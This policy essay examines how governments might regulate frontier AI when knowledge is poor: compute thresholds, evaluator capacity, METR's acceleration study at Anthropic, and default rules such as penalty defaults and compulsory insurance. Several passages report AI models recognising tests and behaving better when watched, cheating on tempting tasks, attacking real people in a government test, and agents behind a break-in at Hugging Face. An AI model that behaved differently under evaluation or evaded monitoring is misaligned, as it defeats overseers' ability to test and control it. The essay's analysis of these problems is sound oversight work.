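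A narrower rule might work better. It could forbid a company to let an AI system start a large training run, or change the weights of a frontier model, unless a named employee had approved that step. The company would log each approval, and a court could read the log. Tired engineers might approve every step without reviewing it properly, but the court could see from the log how little time they had spent.

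### Whether an agency can keep the line up to date

Compute thresholds fail mainly by missing dangerous models, and they miss more every year. The Act's precursor traits are too broad, covering almost every frontier model. Conduct rules cover the right acts but often apply too late to prevent them.

The usual remedy is to let an agency update the definition, which helps most when the definition relies on compute. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without new legislation. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, and a company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. In California, a state department will recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

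If an agency takes nine months to change a threshold, the new figure will already be more than twice as high as it should be at the slow rate of progress, and more than 20 times as high at the fast rate.

Congress could avoid that delay by writing the decline into the statute, for instance by dividing the threshold by three every January. Developers would know the limit years ahead. But the threshold would fall from 10^25 to 10^22 in a little over six years, and a model with a billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, reaches 10^22 after training on 1.7 trillion tokens. By then the law would cover many harmless projects. Updating the threshold therefore postpones the problem, perhaps by several years at the slow rate and by much less at the fast one.

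For abilities, US drug law offers a useful precedent. Chemists used to evade bans by slightly altering a banned molecule. Since 1984 the attorney general has been able to ban a new drug temporarily after 30 days' notice. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1991, even though people can go to prison for dealing in a drug that an official, not Congress, has banned. Congress could similarly let an AI regulator add precursor traits and define them more precisely. The regulator might replace "greatly accelerate" with a score on a published test, which would give developers the warning that *Johnson* requires.

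Drug schedules work because a laboratory can identify a molecule with near certainty. No test of an AI system is that reliable, so it would be unwise to imprison someone on the basis of a test score alone. A compute threshold is good enough for deciding which developers must notify a regulator and submit to testing, since developers can calculate their compute in advance. Criminal penalties should apply to what a developer knowingly does, such as concealing a large training run or releasing a model after it has failed a required test. A company whose model turned out to be unexpectedly good at hacking would commit a crime only if it hid or ignored the result.

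## What regulators are able to know about AI systems

Punishing a company for releasing a model that failed a required test makes sense only if the test shows how the model will behave in use. To decide sensibly whether to permit a system, a regulator would need to know what the system can do, what it tends to do when left to itself, how fast its successors are improving, and what people would lose without it. AI companies hold most of the evidence about their models' abilities, behaviour and progress, while their customers know more about the benefits.

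### Measuring what a model can do

To find out whether a model could break into a hospital's network, a tester builds a copy of such a network, gives the model tools, and records how far it gets. The result is a minimum, because someone who runs the model for longer, or runs many copies, may get further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. A government tester with a small computing budget could therefore approve a model that can do much more when its developer or a rich attacker runs it.

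Models also now answer nearly every question correctly on many tests, so a better model can hardly score any higher. In the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Harder tests are expensive because testers usually have to pay skilled people to attempt the tasks first to gauge their difficulty.

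### Staff, money and access

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in November 2023, describes itself as the world's largest government team for research on AI safety and security. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. It tests leading models before and after deployment, but no British law requires companies to provide their models for testing.

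The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also depends on companies' cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models before release, and the president's June 2026 order only invited developers to give the government early access. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the centre in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. The draft Great American AI Act would raise that to $100 million a year.

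The EU's AI Office can compel access, but its evaluation unit started with only 36 people, so it also hires outsiders. In 2025, the European Commission offered about €9 million in contracts for help assessing dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and METR gives the office technical assistance.

These bodies are small compared with the companies they watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. A company with an annual AI research budget of $1 billion spends the equivalent of CAISI's 2024 budget in four days.

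The EU can compel a company to open up its model but has few people to examine it, while the UK has the experts but relies on companies to grant access voluntarily. Sharing test results would help both, though companies might show the UK less if they expected the findings to reach EU regulators, who can fine them.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests show what a model tends to do only if it behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Many models can now tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that a model may state its suspicion in its reasoning or answer, or the suspicion may be visible only in its internal workings.

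AISI tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released the model in November 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This suspicion may not have changed the model's behavior, since it might have behaved as intended anyway.

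Anthropic used a stricter measure in its own tests. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored how much the model's suspicion that it was being tested had shaped what it did. The suspicion was connected to a concrete choice or action in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5, an earlier model. But cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about which way the suspicion pushed the model's behaviour, or how far. It would also help to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. If it did so 96% of the time there too, its behaviour under test would be a fairly good guide to its behaviour in ordinary work.

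A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, an official who ran only tests that the model could recognise would think Fable 5.2 far more honest than it is.

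Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied a British government test in which the model tried to attack real people. It found that in replications the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

Car regulators have dealt with a similar problem. Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, so investigators could look for the people who ordered it. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, so there may be no culprit for investigators to find.

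One way to assess models in practice is to watch them while they work. Companies commonly have one AI agent review a second agent's actions and the reasoning text the second agent writes while planning them. AISI's testing indicates that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts about how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor, and investigate after an incident. A regulator who planned to make up for unreliable tests with close monitoring might therefore find both getting worse at the same time.

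### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders have difficulty seeing how fast AI models are improving because a company may use its best models for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Anthropic let METR study its progress from inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

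METR's access was generous but incomplete. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. METR did learn when models became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which let it place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

METR then measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic tunes its models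 to benchmarks less than others do, or because the index had scored its earlier models too low.

Based on all its evidence, including some it could not publish, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and its team was not unanimous. It is also uncertain how far progress on tasks with clear answers carries over to messier work.

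Outside the company, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures in April. But Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, and public scores can't show how much AI is helping with the research. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

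### Why the cause of the speed-up matters

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He uses a simple model in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Quadrupling labour alone, counting work by both people and AI, speeds up progress by a factor of about 2.1, compared with about 1.9 for quadrupling only research compute, the hardware that runs experiments. Once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more of this hardware, which makes it easy to credit AI with gains that came from the hardware.

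A regulator who wanted to slow the process would need to know how much it depends on AI labour and how much on research compute. If AI labour is the main cause, the regulator would have to restrict how a company uses its own models, which is hard to police. If research compute matters as much as Tadepalli thinks, the regulator could limit that instead, which would be easier because chips can be counted. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through.

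Figures from inside a company can also mislead anyone who doesn't know what they measure. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how that figure could be consistent with the models' rate of improvement only doubling, but an official who heard it might conclude that the models were improving 12 times as fast. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

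Overall progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If the two had contributed equally and only software sped up, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows a range of two to three times. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so labour is only one input to better software. If labour and experiments matter equally, software improves with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up four to nine times to make software improve two to three times as fast. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

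That is close to the staff's own guess. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because METR considered the polls very loose evidence and Cotra's result depends heavily on its assumptions.

### What Anthropic kept from the public

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts METR considered. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check the analysis behind this finding.

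Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish the information, since a method for faster AI research would spread the danger METR was studying, but that reason doesn't justify withholding the evidence from officials who must keep it secret. Medicines regulators routinely read companies' trade secrets. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

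The assessment also shows why Anthropic's public reports were a poor guide to the pace of progress. According to Brinsa, the company described the speed-up from AI in the public version of its August risk report as significant but short of the doubling at which its safety policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It considered this more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

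Nobody can measure research speed well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording sounded more certain than Anthropic was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's February report also had weaknesses. The company relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere.

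METR could criticise Anthropic because it controlled its own methods and conclusions, but it still depends on companies for access. It acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies give it access again. One member of its team discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. A regulator with a legal right of entry would not need companies' permission, though its staff would still get job offers from them.

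### Forecasts that missed the pace

Outside experts may not have predicted AI progress much better than officials would have. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

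Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Anyone who assumed that growth would slow as the companies got bigger would have guessed too low.

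Todd also underestimated progress, though he was more bullish than most. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic either, according to Mowshowitz, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026.

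Eighteen months of fast progress is a limited test of forecasters, because anyone who always predicts fast progress will look right. The record still gives officials a reason to take company leaders' predictions seriously, even though they have products to sell. It also suggests that a regulator who waits for most experts to agree that a capability is close will often act late.

### What people lose when a model stops

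The Commerce Department kept Fable 5 from customers for 18 days in June 2026. Anthropic could count the cancelled sessions, but it couldn't know how much each one mattered to the customer. A software company might have lost a week's work, while a student might have switched to another chatbot within a minute. A regulator could learn much of this by surveying a sample of customers, which would be cheap and much less intrusive than reading their conversations.

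Later losses are harder to estimate. If a regulator blocks a model before release, there are no customers to ask, and nobody can identify the patient whose drug took two years longer to arrive. The harm from a model that a regulator wrongly allows is usually much easier to see, so officials who fear blame may be too quick to block models.

### Whether regulators can understand enough

Some opponents of regulation think officials can never understand frontier AI well enough to govern it. The people who know most about a model learn about it by building it and working with it daily, and the model may be obsolete before an agency has hired anyone to study it. People who follow AI for a living have also forecast its progress poorly, which supports this view.

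Developers don't fully understand their systems either. OpenAI took 12 days to discover that its own agents were behind the main attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's staff could not agree on how much of the company's acceleration came from AI, and METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This weakens the claim that everyone else should defer to the developer, though it doesn't qualify a regulator to decide. The developer's advantage is mainly that it has more evidence, which it can hand over.

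Regulators in other industries often know less than the companies they supervise, and they rely on disclosure, inspection and audit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. These inspectors don't need to know how to design a reactor to notice that a pump has failed its test three times. An AI inspector could likewise check whether a company ran the tests it promised, responded to alarms and stopped a run when its rules required it to. Such an inspection might have helped at OpenAI in June, when staff saw an alert and let the evaluation continue.

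Audits work less well when nobody knows what to measure. Accountants can check a company's books against detailed, shared rules, and they still miss frauds. No comparable rules exist for deciding whether a model is safe, so the auditors Illinois will require from 2028 will check only whether a company follows its own framework.

Governments can also build their own expertise, and METR's work suggests that the most useful first steps take little staff time. With two and a half people working for 11 weeks, about half a year of one person's time, METR produced the best outside estimate of how fast a leading company is progressing. The EU's evaluation unit could do the same at several companies a year if it had the access. Companies are already granting some access. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave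 METR's researchers the same kind of access to its internal systems that its employees have.

### Which gaps money would close

With more money, governments could test models using as much computing power as a serious attacker might. They could also pay for harder tests, surveys of customers, and inspectors who work full-time inside the companies, and they could more easily keep staff whom the companies want to hire. But more funding wouldn't give agencies access to evidence that a company is free to withhold, so the American and British agencies would also need a legal right to see unreleased models and the material that Anthropic redacted.

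Closing other gaps will require new science. Nobody can reliably show that a model which behaves well when it suspects a test will also behave well when it doesn't. Researchers can look for signs of suspicion in its internal states, but they can't yet be sure of finding them all. Nobody can accurately predict before a training run what the finished model will be able to do, either. An authority that licensed training would want to know this most. A larger agency could fund this research, as Britain's institute does, but it could not promise legislators an answer by a particular date.

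## How to choose a default rule when knowledge is poor

When an authority can't yet judge an AI system, a default rule determines whether the system may run in the meantime. The less the authority knows, the more cases fall under the default. Suppose companies release 100 powerful models a year and an agency has the staff to examine 20. The default applies to the other 80, and to any of the 20 on which the examiners reach no conclusion. It also applies during review, so if a review takes three months and developers replace their models every six, the default governs half of each model's useful life. The choice of default therefore determines most of a slow agency's results, while it would make little difference to those of a fast, expert one.

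The Knight Institute essay on democratic regulation warns that democratic responses are too often late, confused or incomplete, and that without careful planning, companies' own institutions may end up governing AI. A default of "allowed unless forbidden" leads to the same result if nobody forbids anything.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained that authorities can easily change a technology early on, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it and change is slow and expensive. Croy recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 a government could have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Later governments understood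 the harm, but by then whole economies depended on cars.

Regulators risk acting too late if the default is "allowed unless forbidden", and they must act before anyone knows much if it is "forbidden unless allowed". With AI, the time between knowing too little and being too late can be very short, because a company that publishes a model's weights gives up control of it in an afternoon.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* (*UCLA Law Review*) finds that governments have often controlled dangers they understood poorly. Nuclear power and aviation became fairly safe because competent organisations ran a limited number of facilities, engineers added several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposed strict control. Biologists halted some early genetic engineering experiments while experts assessed the risks, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. The article notes that the good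 outcome may have been luck.

The article groups AI with nanotechnology and synthetic biology as harder to regulate, because each name covers many different activities and rules can easily miss the dangerous ones. Frontier training is more like nuclear power, since few companies can afford it and it needs large data centres. But there is less agreement that it should be strictly controlled than there is for nuclear power.

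### Precaution and its critics

The precautionary principle is the best-known argument for acting early. Governments agreed to a mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stronger version requires anyone who wants to do something risky to prove first that it is safe, so the activity is forbidden unless allowed. The Statement on Superintelligence takes the stronger approach.

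The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because forbidding something also creates risks. A ban on a capable model might delay a drug or leave flaws in a hospital's software for attackers to find. Soft Machines' *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* also argues that failing to innovate can be irresponsible.

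Sunstein's objection shows that caution does not always favour a ban. The objection is much weaker when one mistake would be far larger or more permanent than the other, and Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophe. The choice of default rule therefore depends on how likely and how large each loss is.

### A worked example

Suppose each system in some class brings a benefit of $5 million but has a 1% chance of being dangerous and causing a loss of $1 billion. The expected loss is $10 million per system, which is more than the benefit, so a regulator who knows nothing else should forbid the whole class.

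Now add a test that flags 90% of dangerous systems and, by mistake, 10% of safe ones. The chance that a system is dangerous even though it passed is

(0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.90) ≈ 0.0011

or about 0.11%. The expected loss falls to about 1.1, and the regulator should permit any system that passes.

But frontier models can often recognise a test. Suppose dangerous systems learn to behave well during this one, so that it flags only 20% of them. The table shows the results for 10,000 systems, 100 of them dangerous.

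| | Original test | Test that models recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems flagged | 90 | 20 |
| Safe systems flagged | 990 | 990 |
| Dangerous systems that pass | 10 | 80 |
| Safe systems that pass | 8,910 | 8,910 |
| Chance that a system is dangerous after a pass | 0.11% | 0.89% |
| Expected loss after a pass | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Best decision after a pass | Permit | Forbid |

A regulator who permits every system that passes the original test produces a net gain of 34,600. If the regulator keeps this rule after models learn to recognise the test, the gain becomes a net loss of about 35,000. The regulator might not notice the change, because the test still flags about a tenth of all systems.

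A poor test therefore removes the reason for relaxing a ban. With these numbers, a pass justifies permission only if the test catches at least 55% of dangerous systems. But a poor test alone doesn't justify a ban. If only 0.3% of systems were dangerous, the expected loss would be 3, and the regulator could reasonably permit them all without testing.

### Where the arithmetic fails

The example assumes a 1% chance of danger, but nobody knows the real figure, and informed people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by far more than a factor of ten. Without a test, the regulator should switch from permitting systems to forbidding them once the chance of danger exceeds 0.5%. With the original test, the regulator can permit systems that pass as long as the chance of danger before testing is below about 4.3%. With the test that models recognise, that limit falls to about 0.56%.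 A good test therefore makes the decision less dependent on a guess about the chance of danger than a poor one does.

Expected values also make most sense when society can absorb a loss and make up for it with gains from other systems, which is impossible after human extinction. Treating extinction as a very large loss doesn't help much. If the loss were a billion, a chance of one in 200 million would be enough to cancel a benefit of 5, and no test could rule out a chance that small. A regulator following this calculation would forbid nearly everything, including systems that hardly anyone worries about.

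### Keeping the choice reversible

Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that people can correct, meaning those whose mistakes come to light quickly and cheaply, do little damage, and take little time or money to undo. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a related argument in 1974 about developing wild land. A government that leaves a valley alone can still build a dam there later, but it can't get the valley back once it's flooded. If the government expects to learn more, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, so the dam should have to do better than break even.

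For AI, the right default can depend more on whether a release can be reversed than on the model itself. Suppose a company keeps the model from the worked example on its own servers and can withdraw it fast enough to limit the loss to 300. The expected loss is then 3, so the regulator can permit the model without any test. If the company publishes the weights, it can no longer withdraw the model, so the expected loss returns to 10 and the regulator should refuse.

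Croy objects that reversibility costs money, and that early in a technology's life nobody can tell how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy also thinks that complete ignorance gives no reason to prefer one option over another, and would settle for developers including some correctable options among those they pursue. This is a good objection to Collingridge's general theory, but it is weaker for frontier AI because some of the costs are already known, such as the computing power that OpenAI's new monitoring uses.

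The easiest rule to reverse isn't always the most cautious one. A ban can be hard to undo if researchers move abroad or if the agency that enforces it comes to depend on it for funding. The effects of some thinking are also impossible to reverse. If a model breaks a widely used encryption code, researchers will still know the method after the model is switched off.

### Penalty defaults

A default can also help a regulator learn. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner developed this idea for contracts in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). Courts often fill a gap in a contract with whatever most people would have agreed to. Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a term the better-informed party dislikes, because that party will then reveal what it knows to get a different one. They called such a term a penalty default.

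Their best-known example is an English case from 1854, *Hadley v. Baxendale*. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft to the engineers making a new one. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because it found that the mill's owners had not told the carrier how much depended on the delivery. Under this rule, customers with an unusual amount at stake have a reason to say so, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

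AI developers know more about their models than regulators do. If the law allows a model unless the regulator objects, a developer gains little by handing over evidence and may give the regulator a reason to object. If the law forbids the model until the developer makes a case for it, a developer who stays silent can't get it allowed. In the worked example, a developer who could show that its model had only a 0.1% chance of being dangerous would do so at once, because the expected loss would fall to 1. Once the safest developers had done this, the remaining models would be more dangerous on average, so regulators would have good reason to suspect any developer who stayed silent. A company could still keep information from the public, as Anthropic did with parts of METR's report, but anything it withheld from the regulator would count against it.

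This approach has two main weaknesses. The first is that a company might run ten tests and submit only the three that went well. The law could prevent this by making developers register important tests before running them, as US law already requires for most drug trials. The second is harder to fix, because a penalty default can't make a developer disclose what nobody knows. If the developer can't tell whether its model behaves well only under test, the penalty would at least give it a strong reason to pay for the research.

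### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law or order expire on a set date unless the authority renews it. Legislators can pass such a rule while they know very little, but they need to know much more by the expiry date. Otherwise they may renew it out of habit or let it lapse for political reasons.

Both have happened in the United States. Congress set several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then extended some of them repeatedly until they lapsed in 2020. The 1994 assault weapons ban expired after ten years, while researchers still disagreed about how much good it had done.

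The law also has to specify what happens after a rule's expiry date. An activity becomes legal when a ban on it expires and illegal when its permit expires. Expiry suits emergency bans such as the one on Fable. For the most dangerous activities, expiring permits would be safer, because a distracted regulator could otherwise leave an old approval in force for a system that has since changed.

A sunset clause works best if somebody investigates the problem before it expires. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make dangerous viruses spread more easily, and commissioned a risk assessment. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a new review process. A pause in AI training with no research budget would probably leave legislators as uncertain as before.

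### Staged permission

A regulator can also grant permission in steps. Drug companies usually try a new medicine on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then often thousands, and regulators can stop the trials at any point. In The Hastings Center's *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?*, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno suggested similarly requiring AI developers to assess the implications before they take critical steps. He warned that once a machine had surpassed human intelligence, recalling it might be pointless.

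An AI company might first run a model on an isolated network, then release it to its staff, then to a few thousand vetted customers, and then to the public. It would publish the weights last, if at all. The regulator would need to know what to watch for at each step, and for how long. By a statistical rule of thumb, it takes about three million trouble-free sessions to be 95% confident that a fault occurs less than once in a million sessions. A popular chatbot could reach that number within a day, though a drug company could never run a trial that large.

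The rule of thumb assumes that later sessions will resemble earlier ones, but they may differ because criminals can wait for the public release and a model may behave better when a session looks like a trial. Staged permission also does not prevent harm at the first step. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so the first step needs especially strong containment.

### Liability and insurance

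A government could let developers release what they like but make them pay for any harm. The regulator would not have to predict which models are dangerous, because developers would have a financial reason to find out. But the regulator would need to know who caused the harm, and in the Hugging Face break-in that was unclear at first. A liability law should therefore require developers to keep detailed logs.

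Liability fails when the harm is larger than the company's assets. Suppose the developer in the worked example has assets of only 200. It can't lose more than that, so its expected payment is 2. If it keeps the whole benefit of 5, it will release the model, even though the expected loss to everyone is 10.

Compulsory insurance can fix this. If the developer must buy cover for the full 1,000, an insurer that knows the odds will charge at least 10, and the developer will withhold the model. If the model passes a good test, the insurer can lower the price to a little over 1.1. But if models have learned to recognise the test, a sensible insurer will charge at least 8.9. The insurer would lose a lot of money by trusting a bad test, so it has a stronger reason than most officials to check whether the test works.

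Insurers can't cover the largest disasters, though. US law makes nuclear operators buy private insurance and share the cost of bigger accidents, up to a total of about $16 billion. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, more than ten times that limit. Insurers also have few past AI accidents to base prices on. And the threat of paying for human extinction would deter no one, because nobody would be left to file a claim.

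### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers. The government would set a goal, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator and obey its rules, but could switch to another regulator. The regulators would compete on price and efficiency, and any that missed the government's goal could lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark hope that the chance of profit would attract engineers and investors whom governments can't attract. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would have to hire one of these regulators.

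The government would still need to know whether the regulators were achieving the goal. That is fairly easy for car accidents, which officials can count, but much harder for rare catastrophes. To reduce the risk of biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark would have a group of experts decide whether a regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that attackers can't get significant help from a model. If models recognised the tests, those experts would face the same difficulty as any government tester.

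Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a type of AI, which is close to the situation at the frontier. Private regulators might also be lenient to win customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies took fees from the banks whose investments they rated, and gave top ratings to many investments that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark blame this partly on the lack of formal government oversight.

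Staff could have conflicts of interest too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that private regulators are likely to recruit from AI companies and that these recruits may still have a financial stake in those companies. Its possible remedies include requiring staff to sell these investments, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off governing boards, and limiting their share of the staff.

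California has adopted a weak version of this idea. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 requires a state agency to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade group feared they would add to a patchwork of standards.

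The other law, SB 813, lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". They may charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). This restriction applies a sensible lesson from the credit rating agencies, although an auditor may still worry about losing a customer it criticises.

SB 813 leaves out most of what would make the system work as Hadfield and Clark intended. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a version from the summer that would have created a commission to write safety standards for the auditors, which the final law omits. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that supporters had also wanted to reward certified companies with some protection from lawsuits. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit but doesn't have to accept its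 conclusions. Developers also don't have to hire one of these auditors before releasing a model in California, so the default there is still "allowed unless forbidden".
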